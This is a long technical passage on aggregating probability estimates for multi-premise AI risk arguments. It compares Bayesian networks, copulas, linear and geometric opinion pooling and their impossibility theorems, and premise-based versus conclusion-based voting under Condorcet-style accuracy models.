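A common cause also lowers the probability of a catastrophe that needs only one of several events, because the events then tend to happen in the same futures. With the three premises above, the chance that at least one is true would be 87.5% if they were independent, but it is only 63.5% when all three depend on whether the world is hard or easy. This matters for models with alternative routes to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines such routes with a formula that assumes they are independent, and where routes share a step, it calculates the probability of that step directly.

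### Bayesian networks

With six premises and several common causes, the reweighting is too much to do in one's head. A Bayesian network organizes the calculation in a diagram, where nodes represent events or states and arrows represent conditional dependencies (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

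The hard-and-easy example is a network with one node for the type of world and an arrow from it to each premise. For six premises it needs 13 probabilities, one for the hard world and two for each premise. Without the network, specifying the probability of every combination of six true or false premises would take 63 numbers. The reduction comes from assuming that only the type of world connects the premises. If that assumption is wrong, the network gives wrong answers, and modellers rarely have the data to validate the arrows they draw.

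Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built networks for nine kinds of cyberattack. The common cause in these networks is the ability of the attackers' AI, measured by the hardest problem it can solve in a standard set of security tests. When a user raises that ability, the estimated chances of success at separate stages, such as breaking into a computer network and running malicious code there, can change together.

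An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of success is again a chain-rule product. But the experts conditioned each stage only on the one just before it. Murray and colleagues justify this by noting that failure at any stage makes the whole attack fail, which isn't quite enough. The shortcut is exact if success at one stage implies success at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier stages provide no further information. Neither is true in the hard-and-easy example, where conditioning on the previous premise alone gives 33.6% instead of 36.5%. With six premises it gives 18.5% instead of 26.6%. The error in the cyberattack models should be smaller, because the experts also knew how capable the AI was supposed to be, which accounts for some of the dependence between stages.

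The team acknowledges another weakness, which is that each stage can only succeed or fail. A real attacker might get into a network but leave traces that make it harder to stay hidden later, and the model counts this the same as a clean entry. Carlsmith's fourth premise has a similar problem, because "more than $1 trillion of damage" covers both a disaster just above that threshold and one twenty times as large. These surely differ in how likely they are to end in the loss of all human power, but a respondent who answers the fifth question has to average over disasters of every size above the threshold.

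### Copulas

Modellers may know that several risks tend to occur together without knowing why. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests copulas for such cases, though its own cyberattack example doesn't use them. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing them. By Sklar's theorem, which Perrier (2025) applies to AI in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, any joint distribution can be described as a set of separate distributions plus a copula. An analyst can therefore keep every premise at 50% and change only the strength of the dependence between them.

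The Gaussian copula is a common choice. For true-or-false premises, it works as though each premise had a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and came true whenever the score passed a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoffs to give each premise the right probability, then lets the scores be correlated. For three premises at 50% each, the results are:

| Correlation between each pair of scores | Probability that all three premises are true |
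|---|---|
| −0.5 (the lowest possible for three scores) | 0% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.84 | 36.5% |
| 1 | 50% |

The Fréchet bounds give the range from 0 to 50%. A correlation of 0.84 reproduces the figure for the hard and easy worlds, but the results differ for longer arguments. With six premises, the same correlation gives about 30%, while the two worlds give 26.6%. The choice of copula therefore affects the result in its own right, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists the difficulty of choosing one as a drawback of the method.

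Perrier used a Gaussian copula to model an imaginary three-stage delivery business, so that bad demand forecasts tended to coincide with slow warehouse work. When AI took over all three stages, the average total fell from 13.0 to 11.8, but the average over the worst 5% of cases rose from 50 to 63. The inputs were hypothetical, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence because the separate distributions also differed between the two versions.

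A copula is meant to combine unconditional probabilities. Conditional probabilities already account for the dependence between steps, so an analyst who also adds a positive correlation "because the steps are related" counts that dependence twice.

### Possible worlds and people

We can replace the two worlds with the worried forecaster, who gave every premise 90%, and the calm one, who gave every premise 10%, and add a third premise. Pooling their conclusions by arithmetic mean gives 36.5%, while pooling their premises gives 12.5%. Averaging their joint distributions gives conditional probabilities of 50%, 82% and 89% for the three premises. These numbers all match those from the hard and easy worlds, because the arithmetic is the same whether we average over worlds or over people.

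Averaging the conclusions amounts to the single coin toss between Aida and Bjorn. Murray and colleagues' simulation similarly picks one expert at random for each run and takes every value from that expert.

The parallel between forecasters and possible worlds is imperfect in several ways. Possible worlds exclude each other, and one of them is real if the list is complete, but two forecasters can both be wrong, or each can be right about a different premise.

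Weights on possible worlds also mean something different from weights on forecasters. If we divide the hard world into two variants, they share its 50% and the total stays the same. If we add a second forecaster who holds the worried view and weight everyone equally, that view's share rises from a half to two-thirds, and the group's figure rises from 36.5% to 48.6%. This increase reflects new information about AI only if the second forecaster reached that view on separate evidence.

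Finally, each forecaster may already be averaging over worlds. Suppose two people agree that the hard and easy worlds are equally likely. If both condition each premise on the earlier ones, both answer 50%, 82% and 89%. Their answers don't covary because they are identical, so the group gets 36.5% whether it pools the premises or the conclusions. If both ignore the conditions, they answer 50% three times and the group gets 12.5%, again either way. Pooling conclusions therefore preserves dependence between the premises only to the extent that forecasters included it in their answers.

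## What the theorems on pooling allow

Pooling can also make premises dependent when every forecaster considers them independent. The worried forecaster (90% on each of two premises) and the calm one (10% on each) both treat the premises as unrelated, but in the average of their distributions, the second premise is more likely if the first is true. To judge whether this is a fault, statisticians and philosophers have listed requirements a group might place on a pooling rule and proved which of them a single rule can meet together.

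### Four requirements

Let P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A) be the probabilities that n members give to an event A, and P(A) the group's probability.

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event | P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)), where the function D may vary with the event |
| Unanimity | If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group | If Pᵢ(A) = x for every i, then P(A) = x |
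| Shared independence | If all members treat two events as independent, so does the group | If Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A) × Pᵢ(B) for every i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) |
| Commuting with news | Updating on news and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating | Pooling the values Pᵢ(A given E) yields P(A given E) |

Theorists usually call locality "independence", which is easy to confuse with the independence of two events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give two practical reasons for locality: it keeps pooling simple, and it stops whoever sets the questions from shifting the group's probability for one event by adding or removing other events. They find locality less convincing for artificial combinations such as "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", where the group should surely consider its members' views on blizzards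 and interest rates separately.

### Why locality leads to averaging

Around 1980, Aczél and Wagner, and separately McConway, proved that when there are three or more possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that satisfies locality for every event and preserves the members' unanimous certainties.

The proof first shows that the group must use the same function D for every event. Suppose tomorrow will be snowy, rainy or dry, and every member rules out rain. Each member then gives "snow" and "snow or rain" the same probability. The group must rule out rain too, so it also gives these two events the same probability. This holds whatever probabilities the members give to snow, so D must be the same for both events. Similar comparisons show that D is the same for all the other events.

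Now the members may disagree freely. Let x be the list of their probabilities for snow and y the list for rain. Since snow and rain exclude each other, the group's probability for "snow or rain" is D(x + y), which must equal D(x) + D(y). So if raising one member's probability from 0 to 10% adds three points to the group's figure, raising it from 10% to 20% must add three more. Each member therefore has a fixed weight, and D is a weighted average.

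The geometric mean of odds is an exception to this result when the group has only one yes-or-no question, but not when there are three outcomes. For the worried and calm forecasters, it gives a 17% chance that both premises hold, 9% that only the first holds and 50% that the first fails, which add up to 76% rather than 100%.

The statistician Norman Dalkey used an impossibility theorem of this kind to argue that no rigorous theory of pooling was possible. *Note—On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates* objected that his theorem relies on an unreasonable "context-free assumption" that the group's figure can't depend on which event is in question. The weather example shows that this assumption is hard to drop, because a group that insists on locality for every event and keeps unanimous certainties must use the same function for every event, even if it didn't intend to.

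### Independence that every member accepts

Even if every member treats the premises as independent, averaging also makes them dependent unless the members' answers on the premises have zero covariance. This is why the worried and calm forecasters' average for the conclusion is 41%, while the product of their averages for the premises is 25%.

In 1977 Robert Laddaga criticised the philosopher Keith Lehrer's proposals for reaching consensus, and independence became an issue in the dispute. Lehrer and Wagner replied in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983), proving that with at least five possible outcomes, the only rules that combine locality with preserving shared independence are those that copy a single member. The conflict therefore isn't limited to arithmetic means.

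The loss looks like a defect in the case of Bill and Sue, who disagreed about a biased coin and about rain. Their average probability of rain is 55%. If the coin lands heads, the probability of rain in their averaged distribution falls to 49%, because Sue thought heads more likely than Bill did and thinks rain less likely. But nobody believes the coin affects the weather, and doing better on one coin toss is hardly evidence that Sue is better at forecasting rain.

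The same arithmetic can be right for AI risk. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias should be more confident of heads on the next toss after seeing heads, even though the tosses are independent for anyone who does know the bias. Similarly, the added dependence can reflect a group's uncertainty about whether to believe the worried or the calm forecaster. It is a mistake only if a forecaster's being right about one premise is little evidence that they will be right about the next.

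Group members' probabilities can also make the same two events independent by numerical accident. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2015), in *Groupthink*, repeat Wagner's example of a die. On a fair die, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Another person might think the die is loaded in a way that happens to leave the two events independent. Nothing is lost if their pooled opinion doesn't keep this independence. Genest and Wagner made further arguments along these lines, but Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, notes that people have often recommended keeping every independence the experts share. The recommendation is strongest where members have a reason to think two events are unconnected, as with a coin and the weather.

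### Pooling before or after the news

Russell and colleagues show how averaging can cost a group money when it receives new information. Half of a company's board gives an anvil factory a two-thirds chance of success and a balloon factory a one-third chance. The other half believes the reverse, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. Both halves therefore put the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 5/9, and the board pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if that happens.

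A year later the anvil factory fails. The members still disagree about whether the balloon factory will fail, and their average probability is 50%, so the board pays $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if it does. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails, a loss of $1,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the board would have lost the same amount by betting that the balloon factory would succeed too.

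The board could have avoided the loss by keeping its original averaged distribution and updating that. The half that expected the anvil factory to fail would then have had two-thirds of the weight, and the chance of the balloon factory failing would have been 4/9, too low to justify the second bet. The loss comes from going back to equal weights after the news. Premise-based pooling by arithmetic mean does the same thing in advance, because it gives each member's conditional probability equal weight.

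Changing the weights makes the two orders agree, whatever the members believe, only if one member has all the weight. Suppose one member has weight w, gives the first premise probability p₁, and is certain that the second is true given the first. The other has weight 1 − w, gives the first premise probability p₂, and is certain that the second is false given the first. Averaging the products gives w × p₁, while multiplying the averages gives w × (w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂). If p₁ and p₂ differ, these are equal only when w is 0 or 1. Russell and colleagues prove that in larger groups, too, linear pooling gives the same result before and after updating on new evidence, whatever the members believe, only if one member has all the weight.

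Other rules do give the same result whether the group pools before or after updating on news, but they must give up another property. Suppose one member gives three outcomes, X, Y and Z, probabilities of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7, and the other gives them 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. A rule that favours neither member and no outcome must give X and Y the same probability. Unanimity requires the group to keep the members' shared probability of 2/7 for Z, which leaves 5/14 each for X and Y. If news then rules out X, the group's probability for Y becomes 5/9. But one member now gives Y 2/3 and Z 1/3, and the other gives Y 1/3 and Z 2/3, so by the same reasoning the group's probability for Y should be 1/2.

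Russell and colleagues also prove that, for two people, the conflict remains even if the pooling rule may favour some outcomes over others. Two equal forecasters who want the same result whether they pool before or after updating on news must therefore accept that the group's probability will sometimes differ from one they both hold.

### Requiring locality only for premises

To avoid the trouble with artificial combinations, Dietrich and List require locality only for premises. The group pools each premise separately, and its other probabilities only have to be coherent with the results. For "rain and heat", for example, Dietrich and List suggest combining the pooled probabilities for rain and for heat with an estimate of how the two are correlated, which the group could get by pooling its members' correlations. The worried and calm forecasters both see no correlation, so this method gives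 them 25% and keeps the independence they agree on.

They offer a rough linguistic test for deciding which claims are premises. A claim counts as basic if a sentence can state it without joining simpler sentences with words such as "and" or "or". "It will rain or it will snow" fails the test, but "CO₂ emissions cause global warming" passes because its truth doesn't follow from whether there are emissions and whether there is warming.

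The main example has three premises about the climate: atmospheric CO₂ is above a certain threshold; there is a mechanism by which CO₂ above that threshold makes Arctic summers ice-free; and Arctic summers are ice-free. The first two imply the third. Other premises may have no logical connection to each other, so any combination of true and false is possible. How freely the group can pool its estimates depends on these connections and on which unanimous certainties must stay certain after pooling.

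| Certainties the group must keep | Three or more logically unconnected premises | The three climate premises |
|---|---|---|
| About any event | Linear pooling with the same weights for every premise | Linear pooling with the same weights for every premise |
| About one premise given another | The same function for every premise, not necessarily linear | Linear pooling with the same weights for every premise |
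| About single premises only | The function can differ between premises | The function can differ between premises |

The proofs use the same two steps as the weather example. First, if every member is certain that two unconnected premises are either both true or both false, each member gives them the same probability. The group must do the same, so the function must be the same for both premises. Second, if every member is certain that exactly one of three premises is true, each member's three probabilities add up to 100%. The group's must too, which makes the function a weighted average.

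"Exactly one of the three is true" isn't a premise, so with unconnected premises this last argument works only for a group that keeps its members' certainties about every event. The argument requires less with the climate premises, because logic already guarantees that CO₂ is below the threshold, or there is no mechanism, or Arctic summers are ice-free. Members only have to be certain that no two of these are true together.

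The same requirements are much more restrictive for yes-or-no judgments, where they make one member a dictator. This is because only weights of 0 and 1 always turn yes-or-no answers into another yes-or-no answer. Forecasters can share the weight, unlike the three judges, because they give probabilities.

The top row of the table fits poorly with the reason for pooling premises, since a group that distrusts "spurious" agreement on compound claims has little reason to protect it. The middle row offers less freedom than it seems to, because the non-linear rule that Dietrich and List construct to prove their point produces only 0%, 50% or 100%. The bottom row is more useful because, for unconnected premises, it allows medians, the geometric mean of odds, or extra weight for engineers on engineering questions.

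### When the premises are conditional

These theorems concern events, which either happen or don't. Carlsmith's first premise is an event, but his later ones, which are conditional, are not. One of them asks whether there will be incentives to build the systems, given that they are possible. If they never become possible, there is no outcome to check. One could replace this premise with a claim about a mechanism, as in the climate example, but the probability that a mechanism exists can differ from the conditional probability. Arctic summers might be very likely to be ice-free given high CO₂ because they would be ice-free at any CO₂ level.

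With this change, a group can still use a different rule or different weights at every step. The proofs above depend on cases in which the pooled values must match or add up to 100%, and a chain of conditional premises contains no such cases.

On the other hand, the group can no longer adjust the conclusion separately. In an extreme version of the earlier example, the engineer is certain that the dangerous system can be built and that nobody would deploy it. The economist is certain that it can't be built but would be deployed if it could. Both are therefore certain that the conclusion is false. If the two premises were events, the group could put each at 50% and still give zero probability to both being true. But the second premise is conditional on the first, so if the group puts each at 50%, the chain rule gives the conclusion a probability of 25%.

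We can also turn Carlsmith's steps into events by asking each member for the probability that the first premise holds, that the first two hold, and so on up to all six. Each of these events includes the next, and Dietrich and List call such a set "nested". They show that none of their requirements forces linear pooling on a nested set. For instance, a group could pool by the median at every step, or by the geometric mean of odds at every step. The pooled probabilities can't rise from one step to the next, because no member's probabilities do.

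This amounts to conclusion-based pooling at every step, and dividing each pooled probability by the previous one gives coherent conditional probabilities. With the geometric mean of odds, the worried and calm forecasters' pooled estimates are 50% for the first premise and 17% for both, so the second premise is 34% likely given the first. Pooling their conditional estimates directly would give 50%.

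The plain geometric mean always makes the two procedures agree, and a group can use it for a nested set if it assigns the remaining probability to the opposite event. However, the rule then treats a claim and its denial differently. It gives the first premise 30% and its failure 70%, even though the two forecasters' answers are equally far above and below 50%. If the question had been whether the premise would fail, the rule would have given failure 30%.

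### Geometric pooling of whole distributions

If a group applies geometric pooling to whole probability distributions, the method can treat a claim and its denial alike and still give the same result whether the group updates on new evidence before or after pooling.

| Outcome | Worried forecaster | Calm forecaster | Geometric mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 81% | 1% | 9% | 18.75% |
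| First true, second false | 9% | 9% | 9% | 18.75% |
| First false | 10% | 90% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

The conclusion gets 18.75%, which lies between the results of using the geometric mean of odds by conclusion (17%) and by premise (25%).

If the group learns that the first premise is true, the "first false" row disappears. The remaining two rows have equal probability, so the second premise is 50% likely. The forecasters' updated answers of 90% and 10% also pool to 50%, so geometric pooling agrees with premise-based pooling on the second premise.

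It disagrees on the first, which gets 18.75% + 18.75% = 37.5%, although pooling the answers of 90% and 10% directly would give 50%. Let G stand for the geometric mean across members, with p and q as their answers to the two premises. Then

odds of the first premise = G(p)/G(1 − p) × [G(q) + G(1 − q)].

The fraction is the geometric mean of the odds. The bracket equals 1 if everyone agrees on the second premise and is smaller if they don't. Here it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which turns even odds into odds of 0.6, or a probability of 37.5%. So disagreement about whether anyone would deploy a dangerous system lowers the pooled probability that anyone can build one. That disagreement can't be evidence about engineering, which makes the effect hard to accept in a rule for AI forecasts.

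The result also depends on how finely the group divides the outcomes. Since both forecasters treat the premises as independent, we can split "first false" according to whether the second premise is true. The worried forecaster's four probabilities are then 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and the calm one's are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. All four geometric means are 9%, so each outcome gets 25% once they are rescaled to sum to 100%. The conclusion's probability is now the same as when the group pools the premises.

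The company board gets the same even split across its four outcomes, so it puts the chance of exactly one factory succeeding at 50%, although every member puts it at 5/9. The board avoids the guaranteed loss by overruling this unanimous opinion and turning down the first bet.

Both examples had four outcomes, and geometric pooling kept the shared independence in each. Russell and colleagues credit Genest and Wagner with proving that it always does so when there are at most four outcomes, but not always when there are more. It can still do so for longer arguments if everyone treats all the premises as independent and the outcomes are all the combinations of true and false premises, because each geometric mean then splits into a separate factor for each premise.

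Carlsmith's questions divide the future into only seven outcomes: the argument fails at one of the six steps, or it never fails. If Aida gives every step 10% and Bjorn gives every step 99%, geometric pooling over these seven outcomes gives a 0.7% probability that the argument never fails. If both also treat the steps as independent and we pool over all 64 combinations of steps holding or failing, the probability is 21%.

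Geometric pooling also never gives more weight to a forecaster whose predictions came true. If all of a forecaster's answers rest on one picture of AI development, a correct prediction is evidence about their other answers too, and geometric pooling ignores that evidence.

### What the axioms leave open

The theorems show what a group gives up by adopting each requirement, but the group needs facts about its members to decide which requirements to adopt. For example, linear pooling adds dependence between steps, and whether that is useful depends on how often people who are right about early steps are also right about later ones. The theorems also don't settle how much weight each person should have or where one premise ends and the next begins, and they don't guarantee that people answer honestly. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves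 that, except in trivial cases, no rule meeting two mild conditions can stop members from pulling the group's probability toward their own by misreporting what they believe.

The requirements concern how the group's probabilities relate to its members' probabilities and to each other, and none of them requires the group's probabilities to be accurate. A rule that always copies one chosen member satisfies all four, even if that member knows nothing about AI.

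## Which procedure gets closer to the truth in formal models

Theorists compare the accuracy of pooling procedures by assuming that a question has a correct answer and that each member of a group has some chance of judging each premise correctly, then calculating how often the group gets the conclusion right. Most of these models use yes-or-no votes and build on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes an odd number of voters, at least three, who make independent errors and each have the same chance, between 50% and 100%, of answering a question correctly. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

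### Three members and two premises

Take a group of three and a conclusion that is true only if two premises are both true. Each member has a 70% chance of judging either premise correctly, whether it is true or false. The majority judges a premise correctly if all three members do or exactly two do, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

If both premises are true, voting on the premises gives the right conclusion only when both majorities are right, and 0.784² is 61%. In a vote on the conclusion, a member says yes only after accepting both premises, which has a probability of 0.7², or 49%. The chance that at least two of the three say yes is also about 49%. Similar calculations give the other rows:

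| Which premises are true | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |
| Average, with all four combinations of true and false equally likely | 81% | 81% |

Compared with voting on the conclusion, voting on the premises makes a group more likely to accept a true conclusion, but also more likely to accept a false one. This is because voting on the premises can turn a "no" into a "yes", as it did for the three judges, but never the reverse.

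The formulas behind the table come from *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz. They assume that the premises are independent and equally likely to be true, and that being right about one premise doesn't make a member more likely to be right about the other. Premise voting is more accurate over most of the range they examine. Conclusion voting does better in small groups, with less accurate members, and when the premises are unlikely to be true.

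Group size matters a good deal. With 11 members instead of three, and everything else as in the table, premise voting is right 92% of the time and conclusion voting 86%. If each premise is only 30% likely to be true, three members do slightly better by voting on the conclusion (89% against 87%), while 11 members do better by voting on the premises, but by less than one percentage point.

### Why a large group can get the conclusion wrong

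If each member of a group is more likely to be wrong than right about the conclusion, Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority vote on the conclusion becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. When both premises are true, a member who independently judges each one correctly with probability p accepts the conclusion with probability p². This is below one half whenever p is below √0.5, or about 71%.

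For instance, members who are right about each of two premises 65% of the time accept a true conclusion only 42% of the time. In a group of 101 such members, a majority accepts it about 6% of the time. If they vote on the premises instead, the chance that both majorities are right is above 99%.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) proves the general result and allows members to be more accurate on one premise than on the other. If both premises are true and accuracy on each is between 50% and 71%, the chance that the conclusion vote is right falls toward zero as the group grows, while the chance that the premise votes are right approaches 100%. If at least one premise is false, the chance of being right approaches 100% under both procedures, and does so faster under conclusion voting.

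The more premises an argument has, the more accurate a member must be on each one to accept a true conclusion more than half the time. With six premises, p⁶ must be above one half, which requires an accuracy of about 89% on every premise. Few people could claim that accuracy on Carlsmith's six questions.

The result depends on members making mistakes on each premise independently. List points out that if each member is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree. In the group of three, either procedure would then recognise a true conclusion 78% of the time. Someone whose answers all follow from one picture of AI development is closer to this case than to the one in the table.

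### Members who vote strategically

The models so far assume that every member votes honestly. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) studies members who all want the group to be right and vote in whatever way best serves that aim. Each member receives independent evidence about the premises. The paper looks for equilibria, which are sets of voting strategies where no member could improve the result by changing only their own strategy.

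They prove that premise voting can always do at least as well as conclusion voting. Members can accept every premise if they would have voted yes on the conclusion, and reject every premise if they would have voted no. The group then makes the same decisions, and this is still an equilibrium. Premise voting also lets members report more detail, which can help. In one example, three members vote on a conclusion that is true if at least two of three premises are. Honest premise voting is wrong 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best possible conclusion voting.

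For large groups, however, de Clippel and Eliaz find that premise voting almost never has more than a marginal advantage. Both this result and List's can hold, though they seem to conflict. In the 101-member example, 42% of members accept the conclusion when both premises are true, 23% when only one is true, and 12% when neither is. A rule that accepts the conclusion when more than a third of members do would therefore usually be right. Under ordinary majority voting, members could get the same effect by changing 30% of their "no" votes to "yes" at random. The three shares would become 60%, 46% and 39%, and only a true conclusion would get a majority.

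A real panel is unlikely to vote this way, and its members would have to know how accurate they all are. But the calculation shows that the problem in List's case is the 50% threshold, since the members' opinions on the conclusion distinguish true conclusions from false ones well enough.

### Giving the conclusion some weight

A group can also use its votes on both the premises and the conclusion. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger study rules that give different weights t to the members' votes on the conclusion in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (2009). For each premise, we take the margin of yes votes over no votes and add t times the margin for the conclusion. The group accepts the conclusion only if the total is positive for every premise. Setting t to zero gives premise voting, and letting it grow without limit gives conclusion voting.

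In their example, a city council of seven must decide whether to build a harbour, which requires enough demand and no harm to a nearby marine reserve. Three members accept both premises, two accept only the first and two only the second. Each premise has a margin of 5 − 2 = 3, and the conclusion has a margin of 3 − 4 = −1. The total for each premise is 3 − t, so the council builds the harbour if t is below 3.

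In a large group facing two true premises, a share p of the members accepts each premise and a share p² accepts the conclusion. The group is therefore right if

(2p − 1) + t × (2p² − 1) > 0.

This gives the thresholds of 50% for premise voting and 71% for conclusion voting. If the conclusion counts as much as one premise (t = 1), the threshold is 62%. Under assumptions much like those of Bovens and Rabinowicz, Hartmann and colleagues recommend giving the conclusion little weight unless the group is small and its members are barely better than chance.

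They also test cases where accepting a false conclusion is worse than rejecting a true one. With 11 members who are right 70% of the time, and premises that are each 70% likely to be true, premise voting still does best. But if each premise is only 30% likely to be true, conclusion voting can do slightly better. It averages 0.94, against 0.92 for premise voting, when a correct decision scores 1, rejecting a true conclusion scores 0 and accepting a false one scores −1. The size of the penalty also affects the comparison. For AI risk, many people would consider missing a real danger the worse error.

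Hartmann and colleagues then compare these rules with an ideal outsider who sees all the votes, knows how accurate the members are and how likely each premise was beforehand, and applies probability theory correctly. In a typical case, premise voting comes very close to this ideal. If the outsider has to guess how accurate the members are, overestimating their accuracy does little harm, because the outsider then mostly follows the majorities on the premises, but underestimating it can do serious harm.

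### Right answers for the wrong reasons

When the conclusion is false, a group can correctly reject it while being wrong about both premises. This happens, for example, when the first premise is true and the second false, but the group believes the reverse. Such accidents partly explain why conclusion voting does well on false conclusions.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often a group is right for the right reasons, meaning that it judges every premise correctly. Under premise voting, this happens when both majorities are right, and the probability of that in the group of three is 61% whichever premises are true. When neither premise is true, premise voting correctly rejects the conclusion 95% of the time, so in about a third of these cases it is right for the wrong reasons.

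Voting only on the conclusion produces no group judgment on the premises, so Bovens and Rabinowicz count conclusion voting as right for the right reasons when more than half of the members each judge both premises correctly. The probability of this is 49% for the group of three. They prove that premise voting always does at least as well by this standard. Whenever most members are right about both premises, a majority is right about each one, but each premise can have a correct majority without most members being right about both.

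Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, consider this comparison unfair because it counts conclusion voting as wrong whenever no combination of answers gets more than half the votes. They propose choosing the combination with the most votes and breaking ties in favour of the member who comes first on a list. In the group of three, this raises the figure for conclusion voting from 49% to 57%, still below the 61% for premise voting. They also prove that, under conditions they consider reasonable, premise voting gets the whole situation right more often than any other procedure.

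Whether the reasons matter depends on what the group's answer is for. As Hartmann and Sprenger point out, a council that rejects the harbour because it doubts the demand has still made the right decision if the real problem turns out to be damage to the reserve. But a rejected job applicant can contest a correct decision if the stated reasons are false. For AI risk, the reasons affect what people do next. A panel that rightly considers a catastrophe unlikely, but credits cautious deployment when the actual obstacle is technical, could misdirect money and regulation.

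### From votes to probabilities

The share of correct yes-or-no answers is a less informative measure for a long argument whose conclusion is improbable. Suppose there are six premises and each is as likely to be true as false, so the conclusion is true in one case out of 64. A group that always says no is right 98.4% of the time, although it never recognises a true conclusion. Three members who are each right about each premise 70% of the time also score about 98.4% if they vote on the conclusion, and only 97.6% if they vote on the premises. But when the conclusion is true, they recognise it 23% of the time if they vote on the premises and 4% of the time if they vote on the conclusion.

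A group can express such differences by giving probabilities, but a model then needs an assumption about how the members' probabilities relate to the truth. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) partly addresses this by proving a version of Condorcet's theorem for several questions at once, with answers that can be grades instead of yes or no. In its model, a judgment can be too low, correct, or too high.

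For probabilities, we can assume that the evidence supports one correct value for each premise, and that each member reports that value plus a personal error. If the errors average to zero, the group's mean for each premise approaches the correct value as the group grows, and the product of those means approaches the correct product. The mean of the members' conclusions instead approaches the correct product plus the covariance of their errors. If people who overestimate one premise tend to overestimate the next, this covariance is positive, and the mean conclusion stays too high even as the group grows.

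Suppose the correct probability is 30% for each of two premises. Half the members are gloomy by temperament and estimate 50% for each premise, and the other half estimate 10% for each. Pooling the premises by arithmetic mean gives the correct 9% for the conclusion, while pooling the conclusions the same way gives 13%. With six such premises, the correct figure is 0.07% and pooling the conclusions gives about 0.8%, roughly 11 times too high.

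Suppose instead that the two halves hold rival theories, and that one theory is right about everything but we have no idea which. This is the same case as the single coin toss between Aida and Bjorn, so 13% and 0.8% are the correct figures. The two accounts fit the panel's numbers equally well, so to choose between them we need to know why the members disagree.

Errors may not average out to zero, especially near the ends of the scale. If the correct value is 95%, a member's estimate can be at most five points too high but can be much too low. If the group's mean estimate is 90% for each of six such premises, premise-based pooling gives 53% instead of the correct 74%.

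### When each member knows something different

Members who reason well sometimes disagree because they have different evidence. Suppose a researcher has studied whether dangerous AI systems can be built, and a regulator has studied whether anyone would deploy them. Without evidence, both would put each premise at 50%. With their evidence, the researcher puts the first premise at 90%, and the regulator puts the second at 90%.

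| | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Regulator | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Averaged conclusions | | | 45% |
| Averaged premises | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| All evidence shared | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The last row assumes that neither person's evidence bears on the other premise. If the two explained their evidence to each other, each would give 90% for both premises. If they don't, both averages are far too low.

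No method of combining the two conclusions can reliably arrive at 81%. If both people had read the same study of the first premise and knew nothing about the second, both would again answer 45%, and that would be correct. The group has to look at the premises to tell these two cases apart.

Premise-based pooling can give each person more weight on the premise they have studied. If the better-informed person on each premise gets three-quarters of the weight, the pooled estimate is 80% for each premise and 64% for the conclusion. Giving that person all the weight recovers the full 81%. Conclusion-based pooling has only one weight per person, and here no choice of weights would move the result from 45%.

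Another method multiplies the odds by a factor for each person's independent evidence, so the group doesn't need to know who has studied what. Evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by nine. For the first premise, the researcher contributes a factor of nine and the regulator, who has no evidence, a factor of one, so the pooled odds are 9 to 1, or 90%. The second premise works the same way. The group does need to know what each person would have said without their evidence, and to be sure that no two people are using the same evidence.

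In *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, Terzopoulou and Endriss prove a similar result for votes. In their model, members who judge only one premise are more accurate than those who judge both. The premises are independent, and each is 50% likely to be true. The most accurate rule takes a weighted majority on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results. A member who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), so adding the weighted votes amounts to multiplying odds.

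A specialist who is right 80% of the time gets about 3.4 times the weight of a generalist who is right 60% of the time, enough to outvote three generalists but not four. Terzopoulou and Endriss give the example of a hiring committee in which one professor has spent all day on a candidate's first paper and calls it excellent, while two others have read both papers and disagree that the first is excellent. If those two are each right 60% of the time, the committee should side with the specialist when the specialist is right more than 69% of the time.

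They also ask how a group should divide the premises among its members. Two people should always take one premise each. In a group of three, two should specialise if specialising makes each of them more accurate than a majority of three generalists, which is right 64.8% of the time when each generalist is right 60% of the time. In all their calculations for groups of five to 15, most members should judge only one premise.

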